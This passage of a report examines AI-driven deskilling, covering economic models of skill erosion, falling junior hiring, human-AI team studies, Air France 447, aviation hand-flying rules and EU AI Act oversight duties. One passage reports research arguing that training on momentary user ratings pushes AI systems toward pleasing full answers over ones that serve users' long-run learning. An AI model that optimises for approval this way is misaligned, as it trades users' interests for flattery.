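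In the augmentation trap, the worker is worse off over her whole career, by her own reckoning, than if the AI had never arrived. She would avoid the trap if she set her own AI use to suit her long-run interests, because she could always choose not to use AI (u = 0). The trap arises only when someone with a shorter horizon decides how much she uses it, or when she decides under pressure to hit this quarter's targets.

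A fall from 10 to 9.97 is tiny, and in this example a slightly better AI, with α above about 1.02, would reverse it. But the calculation treats everything the worker produces as a benefit to her. An employee on a fixed salary may see little of the early gain, and her skill also has value to her outside this job, for instance when she looks for another. If that outside value is more than a sixth of what her skill adds to her output, even the patient decision-maker's choice leaves her worse off. Caosun and Aral expect a software engineer in a city with many employers to resist losing her skill more than an engineer in a company town, who has nowhere else to use it.

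One proposal is to tie part of managers' pay to how skilled their staff are some years later, much as companies make executives wait for their shares. The employer would then have to test staff without AI.

### A better AI

As α rises, the gain from AI eventually makes up for the lost skill. In the example, long-run output stays at or above 1 once α passes 1.25 with the patient decision-maker, or 1.52 with the impatient manager. But a better AI is also a reason to use it more, and at those two thresholds the worker's skill settles at 0.75 and 0.48, respectively.

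So improving the AI removes the loss of output but makes the loss of skill worse. A firm that cares only about output can accept this, but a hospital that relies on its doctors as a fallback can't. The equations also leave out the days when the AI is down, when the manager's worker would produce 0.74 instead of 1.

The result depends heavily on the skill equation, in which any use of AI reduces skill and lasting skill is proportional to the share of work people still do themselves. That is probably too pessimistic for experienced people. Under this equation, a doctor who handed over half her work would lose about 30% of her skill within three years. The Japanese colonoscopy doctors showed no such decline over three years, but their program only marks growths on a screen, so they handed over much less than half of their work. If a little practice maintains most of a skill, the conflict between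 efficiency and practice is much milder than in this model.

Caosun and Aral also acknowledge that their model excludes AI that teaches. If the customer-support agents did learn from their assistant's suggestions, their employer faced no trade-off. The model also treats α and β as fixed, but people who get used to a tool may stop questioning it, which lowers β even if the software stays the same.

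When β is below 1, the AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones, and the skills of colleagues using the same tool can diverge permanently. A novice gains a lot from the AI, uses it heavily, learns little, and so has even more reason to use it, while an expert gains little from it and keeps practising. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, workers who start with less than a third of their potential skill end up with none, and those who start above that level reach their full potential. This divergence requires an AI that is good enough to replace a novice but of little use to an expert. Where that condition holds, the risk to novices is a reason to make trainees handle a minimum number of cases before they get access.

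### When the AI sometimes fails

Singh and colleagues model people as a fallback for when the AI fails. They separate the quality of the AI's work when it functions from how often it functions. In the model, a firm employs people who are less productive than the AI, so each case it gives them reduces current output, and the firm must decide how much output to give up.

In Singh and colleagues' model, people learn at a rate proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the chance that the AI fails. The idea is that a worker needs both to see good output and to cope alone, so she learns nothing if the AI never fails or always fails. This formula is an assumption, not a finding. Singh and colleagues say people learn best with a system that "mostly works yet occasionally fails", but their formula peaks when the AI fails half the time, and few firms would keep such a system.

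Below that peak, every improvement in reliability reduces practice. With the learning and forgetting rates that Singh and colleagues use in their figures, a worker whose AI fails half the time must stay involved in about 55% of the work to keep her skill steady. If it fails one time in five, she must stay involved in 75%, and if it fails one time in twenty, 92%. Bainbridge made the same point about industrial plants without a mathematical model.

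A firm whose workers can't leave cuts their practice as the AI becomes more reliable, because it expects to need them to take over less often. This is the opposite of what their skill requires. The firm gives most of the remaining practice to its least skilled workers, who gain more from each hour, and stops once they are good enough to take over.

The pattern can reverse when workers are free to leave. In the model, all firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete for staff by offering jobs that build skill. Firms lose the least output when the people practicing are nearly as good as the AI, and extra skill raises those workers' future wages the most. Firms therefore give the most practice to stronger workers. For example, a hospital afraid of losing its best young planners might let them plan treatments by hand while the weakest trainees approve the program's drafts.

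This competitive version is the only one in which practice can be greatest when the AI is moderately reliable. When the AI hardly ever fails, practice is a poor way to build skill, so a firm attracts few people by offering it. A firm whose AI fails constantly produces too little to pay for practice.

In the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), workers choose how much effort to make, and they make less when the AI does more. If the AI becomes more capable but still fails as often as before, total output can fall, because workers put in less effort and the failures do more damage. This doesn't always happen in the model, but the possibility gives a firm a reason to make the AI slightly less convenient, even if it doesn't care about its workers' careers.

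### Living off other firms' training

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms won't pay for training that is useful to any employer, because a trained worker can demand her full value from her next employer. Trainees pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. Singh and colleagues similarly find that when workers give little thought to what a job teaches, firms offer less practice than they would if workers couldn't leave.

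In another example, two identical firms end up behaving differently. One keeps its workers fully in practice, while the other gives its workers no practice but draws on the same pool of workers when people change jobs. The firm that provides no practice earns 7.73 per worker, and the firm that provides it earns 7.47. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so the example shows that a firm can earn more by relying on the practice a competitor provides, but not that this happens with the AI firms have now.

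Routine work used to reduce this problem, because a radiographer who drafted organ outlines saved the oncologist time while she learned. If a program drafts the outlines in minutes, her practice still takes time but no longer saves the oncologist any.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes the result as a coordination failure. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now and can recruit experienced people trained elsewhere. If every firm does this, in fifteen years there will be few experienced people to recruit. Firms would also lose what juniors learn by working their way up in one place, such as why the firm treats an old client differently, which outside hires can't bring with them. No firm can fix the shortage alone, since its competitors could hire away the people it trained.

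*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the model, AI first takes over work that people have written down in manuals and other documents. Juniors do mostly this kind of work, so the firm needs fewer of them. In every version of the model where junior numbers reach a low point, they reach it in 2027. They then recover, because juniors with AI can do work that used to need a senior. In the baseline version, juniors make up 58% of staff at first and 66% by 2035.

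A recovery in junior hiring would therefore not mean the problem had gone away. In Catrinescu's model, people become senior only by doing work that the AI can't do, and the amount of such work keeps shrinking. Unless a firm deliberately gives that work to juniors and makes them answerable for the result, it can have plenty of juniors and still produce no new experts. The firm in the model loses no output until 2032, then 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. By then, most of the managers who saved money on training will have left.

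These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Catrinescu assumes that expertise comes only from unassisted practice with real stakes, but the evidence on simulators gives some reason to doubt this. She also has no measurement of how quickly AI learns the know-how that experts never write down, and the later results depend on that speed.

Catrinescu also estimates who paid for the expertise that AI now replaces. For one reference team, the workers had borne 93% of the cost of building it. The firm now gets much of that capability for the price of a software subscription. This doesn't make the change inefficient, but people may be less willing to pay for their own training if they expect the return to go to someone else.

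AI may depend on people staying in practice. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models an AI that learns from records of what workers do. Someone who mostly copies the AI adds little to those records, but the harm doesn't fall on her, so people use AI too much. If all new workers start with little skill, a planner who took everyone's interests into account would cut the average share of work handed to AI from 0.88 to 0.39. Even then, some low-skilled workers would remain dependent on AI because their careers are too short for them to catch up.

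The planner's policy raises welfare by 11.8% in the long run. The gain shrinks to about 0.3% once Cai includes the years when people produce less while they rebuild their skills. Most of the benefit goes to people who join the workforce later, while people working now bear most of the loss. The argument also assumes that AI needs fresh examples of human work. Cai concedes that these examples matter less in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and expects them to matter most for professional judgment, where results are slow to appear and hard to score.

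### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

The best evidence comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Using the same data, Catrinescu reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 11% in the more exposed occupations since November 2022 and risen by 10% in the less exposed ones.

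The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found a 16% relative decline after accounting for other changes at each firm. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded technology companies, and the decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it. Brookings cites another study, by Hosseini and Lichtinger, of 280,000 firms. Firms that adopted generative AI cut junior hiring sharply compared with those that didn't, but they laid off few people and their senior staffing barely changed.

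South Korea shows a similar split by age. Young people there lost 285,000 jobs in the four years to June 2026, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI, according to Bank of Korea figures cited in Lee's (2026) Korean review of the evidence, *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가*. People in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries.

AI may not be the main cause. Lee also cites a New York Fed analysis in which job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT was released. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) weighs AI against another possible explanation, that firms were correcting for the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. The European Central Bank attributes the weak market for young workers in the euro area to a cooling economy, and the OECD says the role of language models "appears to be limited", as Catrinescu reports. American employers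 surveyed in spring 2026 planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before, after expecting a small cut the previous autumn.

A general slowdown doesn't easily explain why young people in jobs less exposed to AI did better, or why older colleagues in the same occupations were spared. The hiring boom is a stronger alternative explanation, because firms that have hired too many people usually stop recruiting first, which hits the young. But the gap was still widening in mid-2026, years after the boom ended. AI has probably worsened a decline that began for other reasons, though nobody has shown how much of it is due to AI.

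The cause of a shortage of first jobs matters to the supply of experts mainly because it affects how long the shortage will last. A graduate who can't find a first job because of high interest rates gets no more practice than one who can't find it because a chatbot now does the work, but interest rates eventually come down. The number of young people in work is also a poor measure of how many are learning, because twenty trainees who plan treatments themselves may include more future experts than forty who approve a program's drafts.

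### What people like and what teaches them

Workers and firms can only choose between the tools developers offer, and users' ratings of individual answers help shape those tools. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), argues that such ratings record whether an answer pleased someone at the time, but not how repeated use affects them. A pupil may rate a full solution above a hint that leaves her with ten minutes of work, so training on ratings can favour full solutions. Similarly, training on tired users' approvals could favour plans that are easy to skim.

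Competition also discourages companies from making users practice. Brookings accepts that AI can tutor well, but argues that a company whose chatbot answered homework questions with more questions would immediately lose those users to a rival.

People may also skip practice when it would have taken no extra time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, gave American adults 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Some people predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4o. People accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without the chatbot, but expected it to save more than a minute per task. On average it did not reliably save time, although it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks.

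The chatbot did make the work feel easier, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues think people may mistake this for working faster. The study used small tasks and an old model, and a current agent that does a day's programming in an hour saves time. But a product that makes work feel easier can attract customers even when it saves them no time, and less effort often means less practice.

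Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model the decision to practice when AI is available as a problem of self-control. If resisting temptation takes effort, having AI can leave a junior researcher worse off even if she never uses it, because she may use up her willpower avoiding it and then choose an easier project than she otherwise would have. In standard economics, an extra option can't hurt people because they can ignore it. Fudenberg and Levine's model also allows AI to encourage learning, since a patient person may decide to learn the skill to avoid a constant struggle with temptation.

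Some products could avoid this conflict, as Buçinca and colleagues' contrastive explanations seemed to. A hospital could also choose a planning program that makes its doctors think, even if they would prefer one that doesn't.

Hospitals and companies have reasons to buy the easier tool. Caosun and Aral point out that a tool that preserves skill and one that erodes it both raise output at first, so they look similar in a vendor's demonstration, although the one that erodes skill usually raises output more. To tell them apart, a buyer would have to test how well some staff work without the tool, both before installing it and a year or two later. The vendor has little reason to suggest this test, and the manager who signs the contract may have left before the results come in.

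## When is it reasonable to let a skill go?

Practice takes time and can put patients at risk, so nobody can keep up every skill they once had. People have given up plenty of skills without much regret. Few adults do long division on paper any more, and many drivers would struggle to cross an unfamiliar city with only a map. Some of the skills people now hand to AI may be just as easy to do without.

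### Calculators and satnavs

Calculators are the usual example of harmless skill loss. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. But those pupils also had maths lessons, so the studies don't show that people can skip learning arithmetic. The evidence on GPS is less reassuring. Margondai and colleagues also cite a study in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years.

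Most drivers would probably accept getting worse at reading maps, because a satnav rarely fails, a wrong turn usually wastes a few minutes, and they can relearn the skill quickly if they need it. A mountain guide may use the same device but can't accept the same loss, because a flat battery in fog could kill someone. A nurse can let a calculator work out a dose, as long as she keeps enough feel for numbers to notice when the answer is ten times too high.

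AI models are harder to rely on in this way. A satnav with a flat battery obviously isn't working, but an AI model can give a fluent wrong answer, so its user may not realise that she needs her old skill.

It also matters who chose to give up the skill. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, defines "unlearning" as deskilling that people choose when a skill is no longer of value to them. A driver who stops reading maps has made that choice, but the accountants who forgot how to calculate depreciation had not, because managers decided to buy the software and later to take it away. A worker's consent isn't enough, though, when other people depend on the skill. An oncologist may be glad to stop drawing outlines, but her patients suffer if she later fails to notice a bad one.

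In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, Kwame Anthony Appiah calls the worry about deskilling "far from fanciful". He also argues, in a passage that Bownds (2025) reproduces in *The Age of De-Skilling*, that human capability lies partly in the networks people form. Nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and many others. One person can therefore lose a skill safely if enough others keep it. But people practise each of those trades every day, and if every hospital hands outlining to a program, there may be nobody left who practises it. The accounting firm relied on a single in-house expert, who left soon after the software was gone.

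Losing one skill may also leave more basic abilities intact. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, expect people to lose the particular skills they hand over but think basic abilities such as attention and working memory may hold up better. Training on memory tasks makes people better at those tasks but barely changes their general abilities, so disuse may not change them much either. This inference is indirect, though. Schooling does seem to raise basic abilities slightly, and the effects of offloading over decades are unknown. The argument also doesn't cover judgment, which isn't a basic ability in this sense because people learn it through practice.

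### When the human makes things worse

The case for letting a skill go is stronger if the person using it makes the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

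Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task. In one group of experiments, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, AI alone 73%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it. Across all the experiments, the combination beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

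The type of task also mattered. Teams fell short by 0.27 standard deviations when choosing between fixed options. They came out 0.19 ahead when creating something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance.

Most of these experiments used AI that predates today's language models, so they are mainly of historical interest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find studies and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the newest models,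 and it does not measure whether people kept their skills.

Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. In one that Margondai and colleagues cite, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a more recent randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone.

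In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. The physicians often left out the AI's good recommendations. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and the AI's advice. The physicians evidently knew things the AI had missed, so their skill was worth having, but they used the AI badly.

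Experts can also be wrong when they disagree with an AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for less than three dollars each on average. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the model had been right in every case. Overruling the model on those problems would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. But the experts could recognise their mistakes only because they still knew how to do the calculations.

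*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. In separate experiments where people got advice from an AI but couldn't talk to it, they did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

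Conversation may therefore let people find mistakes they would accept in a finished answer. People who did well alone also tended to do well with AI, which is a reason to keep one's own skill. But these models were old and often wrong. A person can add much less to a model that gets 49 out of 50 answers right, and has more chances to make a correct answer wrong.

Citations may also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues' (2026) *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then saw an AI program's answers with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor had been right and the program was wrong, the doctor kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the program, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.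 The numbers are small, but they suggest that people are least likely to catch a wrong answer when it comes with convincing sources.

These studies don't show that a hospital should let doctors lose their skill and still have them approve plans. The participants relied on skills they already had, and less skilled reviewers would probably do worse. If a doctor's approval makes care worse, the hospital could give her a different part of the task or take her out of the decision. Keeping only her signature could be worse than either. Margondai and colleagues cite Ben Green's survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies can create a false sense of security.

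### Reasons to keep a skill anyway

People may still need a skill that an AI performs better, because the AI can fail or be unavailable. This reason for keeping the skill weakens as AI becomes more reliable, and it weakens further if a hospital, for example, installs a second company's program as a backup. It never quite disappears, because a power cut can disable both programs. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) uses a more extreme case, an electromagnetic pulse, in one of its arguments for keeping certain skills.

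An AI may also be given a case unlike those it was trained on. This reason is weakening too, though not evenly. GPT-6 Astra solved problems with no published answers, but most called for known techniques. In the tests by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, every model did worse when the researchers changed details that didn't affect the right treatment. A model that does worse when irrelevant details change may also fail in unexpected ways on an unusual patient.

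People also need skill to contest a decision. Suppose an insurer's AI refuses to pay for a treatment. The patient needs someone who can judge, independently of the insurer, whether the refusal is justified. A more accurate AI would make fewer mistakes, but the patient would still need a way to show that hers was one of them. A rival AI could help, but if it disagrees with the insurer's, somebody has to decide which one to believe. If the dispute is about how much risk is worth taking, greater accuracy won't settle it.

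Some responsibility can be transferred. A vendor can agree to pay for its program's errors, and nobody expects a doctor to check a blood analyser by hand. But a doctor who recommends a risky treatment has to explain it to the patient and answer for the choice, which she can't do honestly if she doesn't understand it. Better AI doesn't remove this reason to keep the skill when the choice involves values, and Vallor's worry about moral deskilling applies most to such choices.

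A skill can also be worth keeping because the work matters to the person doing it. A writer in Prospect asks whether there is value in people doing tasks that machines may soon do better. There clearly is for chess players, who still enjoy the game even though computers play it far better. This reason doesn't weaken as AI improves, but it varies from person to person. The English radiotherapy staff mostly found outlining tedious. It also doesn't justify burdening someone else, so a radiographer who loves outlining bladders by hand can do it on old scans but shouldn't keep a patient waiting.

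*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* accepts the loss of skills that a pocket calculator replaces, but not of those that support human autonomy, such as making informed choices about one's own life and taking part in democratic decisions. It also opposes losing skills that AI supposedly can't simulate, such as moral thinking. This is the least secure part of the argument, because AI may come to simulate moral thinking well. Even then, people would have reason to make their own moral choices, just as they have reason to choose their own partners even if a program could choose better.

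A skill may also be worth keeping because another one depends on it. Chandra and colleagues think physicists still have to choose which problems are worth solving, because AI agents tend to propose problems that people find uninteresting. Some of the problems in their collection would once have made a good first project for a young researcher, but they now recommend assigning such problems only as exercises. If physicists develop their taste in problems by doing calculations, a generation that never calculates may lack the one ability that AI hasn't replaced. This reason to keep calculating will weaken only if AI develops good taste too, or if people can learn it some other way.

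### A test for a particular skill

For the fallback role, whether to keep a skill depends on how often someone will have to work without the AI, how bad a failure would be, how fast the skill fades, how long it takes to relearn, and whether another check exists. The answers below are rough judgments.

| | City driver reading a map | Radiographer outlining organs | Airline pilot flying by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
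| How often is the fallback needed? | Rarely | When the program is down or its draft is unusable | Rarely |
| How bad is failure? | Lost time | Delay, or radiation in the wrong place | Possibly fatal for everyone on board |
| How fast does the skill fade? | Probably slowly | Unknown | Precision depends on recent practice |
| How long does relearning take? | Hours | Perhaps weeks, using old scans | Simulator sessions, but impossible in mid-flight |
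| Is there another check? | Road signs, passers-by | A colleague or a second program | A second pilot, who may be equally out of practice |

Research gives only a rough idea of how fast skills fade. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles and found substantial loss when people stopped practising. In a newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the loss grew by about 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed, though judgment may fade at a different rate.

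Relearning time also depends on whether anyone still has the skill. The accountants had outside consultants to turn to. A hospital that lets most of its staff stop outlining could keep a few in practice to cover outages and to teach the others if the program turns out worse than expected. That takes far less effort than keeping everyone in practice and makes the decision easier to reverse.

Suppose again that a doctor handles 1,000 cases a year and makes errors in 5% of them with the program and 12% without it. If she stopped practising, her unaided error rate might rise to 30%. If the program is down for 10 cases a year, staying in practice prevents 1.8 errors. But doing 100 live cases unaided to stay in practice causes 7 extra errors. Live practice therefore prevents more errors than it causes only if she has to work without the program on at least 39 cases a year.

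The result changes if she can practise on old cases, which puts no patients at risk and requires only time. It also changes if her skill helps her catch the program's errors on ordinary days. Catching one extra error in roughly every 170 of her other cases would make up the difference. The studies of doctors working with AI leave it uncertain whether she would catch that many, since she might also overrule the program when it was right. A second program that covered most outages would further weaken the case for live practice.

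The calculation works for a hospital because errors are spread over many patients and some treatments can wait. It is much less useful when the fallback is almost never needed but a single failure could kill hundreds of people. For example, a pilot whose automation fails has no time to relearn how to fly manually before landing.

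## What do aviation rules and AI law do to keep people in practice?

Aviation regulators require airlines to keep pilots in practice. AI law mostly requires a competent person to be present and able to step in, but doesn't require that person to keep doing the work.

### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to fly by hand.

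The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. In less than a minute it had left its safe range of speeds and angles and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, and didn't recognise the stall either. Less than three minutes later the plane hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

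The original fault was minor. None of the three speed displays was wrong for much more than a minute, and there was a procedure for flying without them. The copilots said that they had lost their speed readings but never began the procedure.

"Never-skilling" describes this better than "deskilling". The copilots had practised stalls in their basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they first learned to fly Airbus planes. Those sessions took place at low altitude, and the trainees knew the stall was coming. Neither had trained in hand flying at high altitude, or in flying there without reliable speed readings. They didn't get this practice on ordinary flights either, because airline pilots don't fly by hand at that height. Yet both held the required licences, and their training met the regulations.

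More practice might not have saved them, because the stall warning was also misleading. It was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it stopped when the stall was at its worst and came back when the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up again. Crews in earlier incidents had also doubted their stall warnings, so BEA thought other pilots might well have ignored the first warning too.

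BEA also criticised the rules for assuming that pilots would recognise a stall and respond within seconds, even if they had last practised one years before. Regular simulator exercises didn't test this assumption, because they were "repetitive, well known to crews" and left out the shock of a real failure. BEA recommended regular exercises in hand flying close to a stall, including at high altitude, and training scenarios that surprise pilots.

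### What regulators require of pilots

American airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of plane they fly, according to *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. They can do these in a simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline can't fly passengers again until a check pilot has watched her make three more, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The rule doesn't mention the autopilot, so a pilot can satisfy it without hand flying between takeoff and landing.

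Captains must also pass a proficiency check every 12 months and meet a further requirement every six months, according to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*. European rules similarly require three takeoffs, approaches and landings in 90 days and, normally, a check every six months.

A newer American rule comes closer to requiring unaided skill. The eCFR's *Pilots* requires every airline pilot to complete extended envelope training in an advanced simulator every 24 months. Pilots fly by hand at very low speeds, through a departure and an arrival, and without reliable speed readings, which is the failure the Air France crew faced. They also practise recovering from a full stall. The regulator published the rule in 2013 but gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

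None of these rules sets a minimum amount of hand flying on ordinary flights, though regulators encourage it. In a 2013 safety alert, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, warned that continuous use of automation could make pilots worse at recovering a plane quickly. The FAA's fuller guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and possibly an entire flight. The captain decides when this is sensible, based on the weather, the traffic and how tired the crew is. The guidance isn't binding, though the FAA still lists it as active.

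The FAA also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. This is reasonable, since nobody knows how many hours are enough. A quota could also push a pilot who is behind at the end of the month to fly by hand in bad weather.

The European regulator is more cautious than the FAA. Its bulletin on manual flying, revised in June 2025, encourages airlines to include hand flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights (EASA, 2025). EASA notes that the FAA raises the possibility of extensive hand flying in normal operations, but EASA wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it. It also decided that the problem didn't justify a binding safety directive. Hand flying on a passenger flight is realistic practice, but the passengers bear the risk, as patients do when doctors practise on them.

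### Do airlines follow the advice?

The best available check is a ten-year-old audit, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Auditors visited nine randomly selected American airlines. FAA officials estimated that automation flies the plane 90% of the time, but nobody had industry-wide data to confirm this. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

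Two airlines discouraged hand flying under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This policy resembles the FAA's advice, but the airline's senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Simulator training was also less demanding than it appeared. None of the nine airlines' initial training programmes specified how long pilots had to fly by hand, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who did evaluations on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, because it reduces the chance of a mistake. A check flown that way measures how well pilots perform with automation rather than the manual flying skill they need when it fails.

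The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough practice. The FAA agreed and pointed to the exercises that would become compulsory in 2019. The auditors replied that the FAA hadn't explained how it knew these would be enough, and left the recommendation open. The new exercises have probably helped, because they require pilots to fly manoeuvres by hand with the autopilot off. But a few simulator sessions every two years may not make up for the practice pilots no longer get at work.

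Other aviation rules reduce that practice. Above 29,000 feet, planes can now fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, and airlines require the autopilot to keep them at the right height. The FAA also introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automation and satellite navigation. These save fuel and fit more planes into the same airspace, but the auditors expected them to leave pilots with even fewer chances to fly by hand.

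### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's main provisions on human oversight don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An outlining program for radiotherapy would probably fall under the later date because it is a medical device.

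Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market. They must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when something is wrong, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When police or others use AI to identify someone remotely from a face or another physical feature, two people generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

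Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these list what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether she realistically can. An interface can have a clear button for rejecting a treatment plan, but the doctor still has to know when to press it. Adding a second reviewer doesn't help if both have spent five years approving the same program's work.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give those people the support they need. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring skill. A regulator could argue that a hospital breaks this rule if its overseer has lost the ability to judge a plan.

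But the Act doesn't say how to measure competence or how often to check it. Its preamble explains competence partly as an adequate level of AI literacy, which means knowing enough about AI to make informed use of it and understand its risks. Suppose a doctor learned to plan treatments by hand, took a half-day course on the program and has authority to override it, but hasn't planned a treatment herself since 2021. Her hospital could make a good case that it had complied.

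Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. As adopted, it requires providers and deployers to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Commission's 2025 Omnibus proposal would have softened this by having governments encourage literacy instead. Either way, Article 4 covers knowledge of AI, not the work that the AI has taken over.

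| Rule | Status | What it requires | Must the person show unaided skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recent experience | Binding | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Partly, since it doesn't mention the autopilot |
| US extended envelope training | Binding since 2019 | Hand-flown simulator exercises every 24 months | Yes |
| FAA and EASA advice on hand flying | Voluntary | Encouragement to fly by hand, with EASA more cautious | No |
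| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Systems that people can oversee effectively | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Competent, trained overseers with authority | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, Article 4 | In force since February 2025 | Staff who understand AI | No |

Nothing in these three articles clearly obliges a deployer to maintain or test anyone's unaided skill. The biggest practical difference from the aviation rules is that a pilot's permission to fly expires. If she hasn't made her three landings, the airline can't put her on a flight, even if no one has shown that she has become worse. Under the AI Act, someone would have to show that an overseer had lost the necessary competence, but the Act doesn't require anyone to collect that evidence.

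This difference is reasonable. Airline pilots do similar work everywhere, so regulators can list the manoeuvres that matter. The AI Act covers recruitment, credit, border control, medical devices and much else, so lawmakers couldn't have written an equivalent list for every job. Regulators of particular professions are better placed to do that.

### Medical bodies

In its 2024 guidance on large AI models, the World Health Organization warned that doctors could lose skills, leaving them unable to challenge a program's decision confidently or to do the work themselves if a network failed. The American Medical Association's 2026 framework is closer to a rule that doctors stay involved than a rule that they stay in practice, since doctors can remain central to patient care and still get worse at it.

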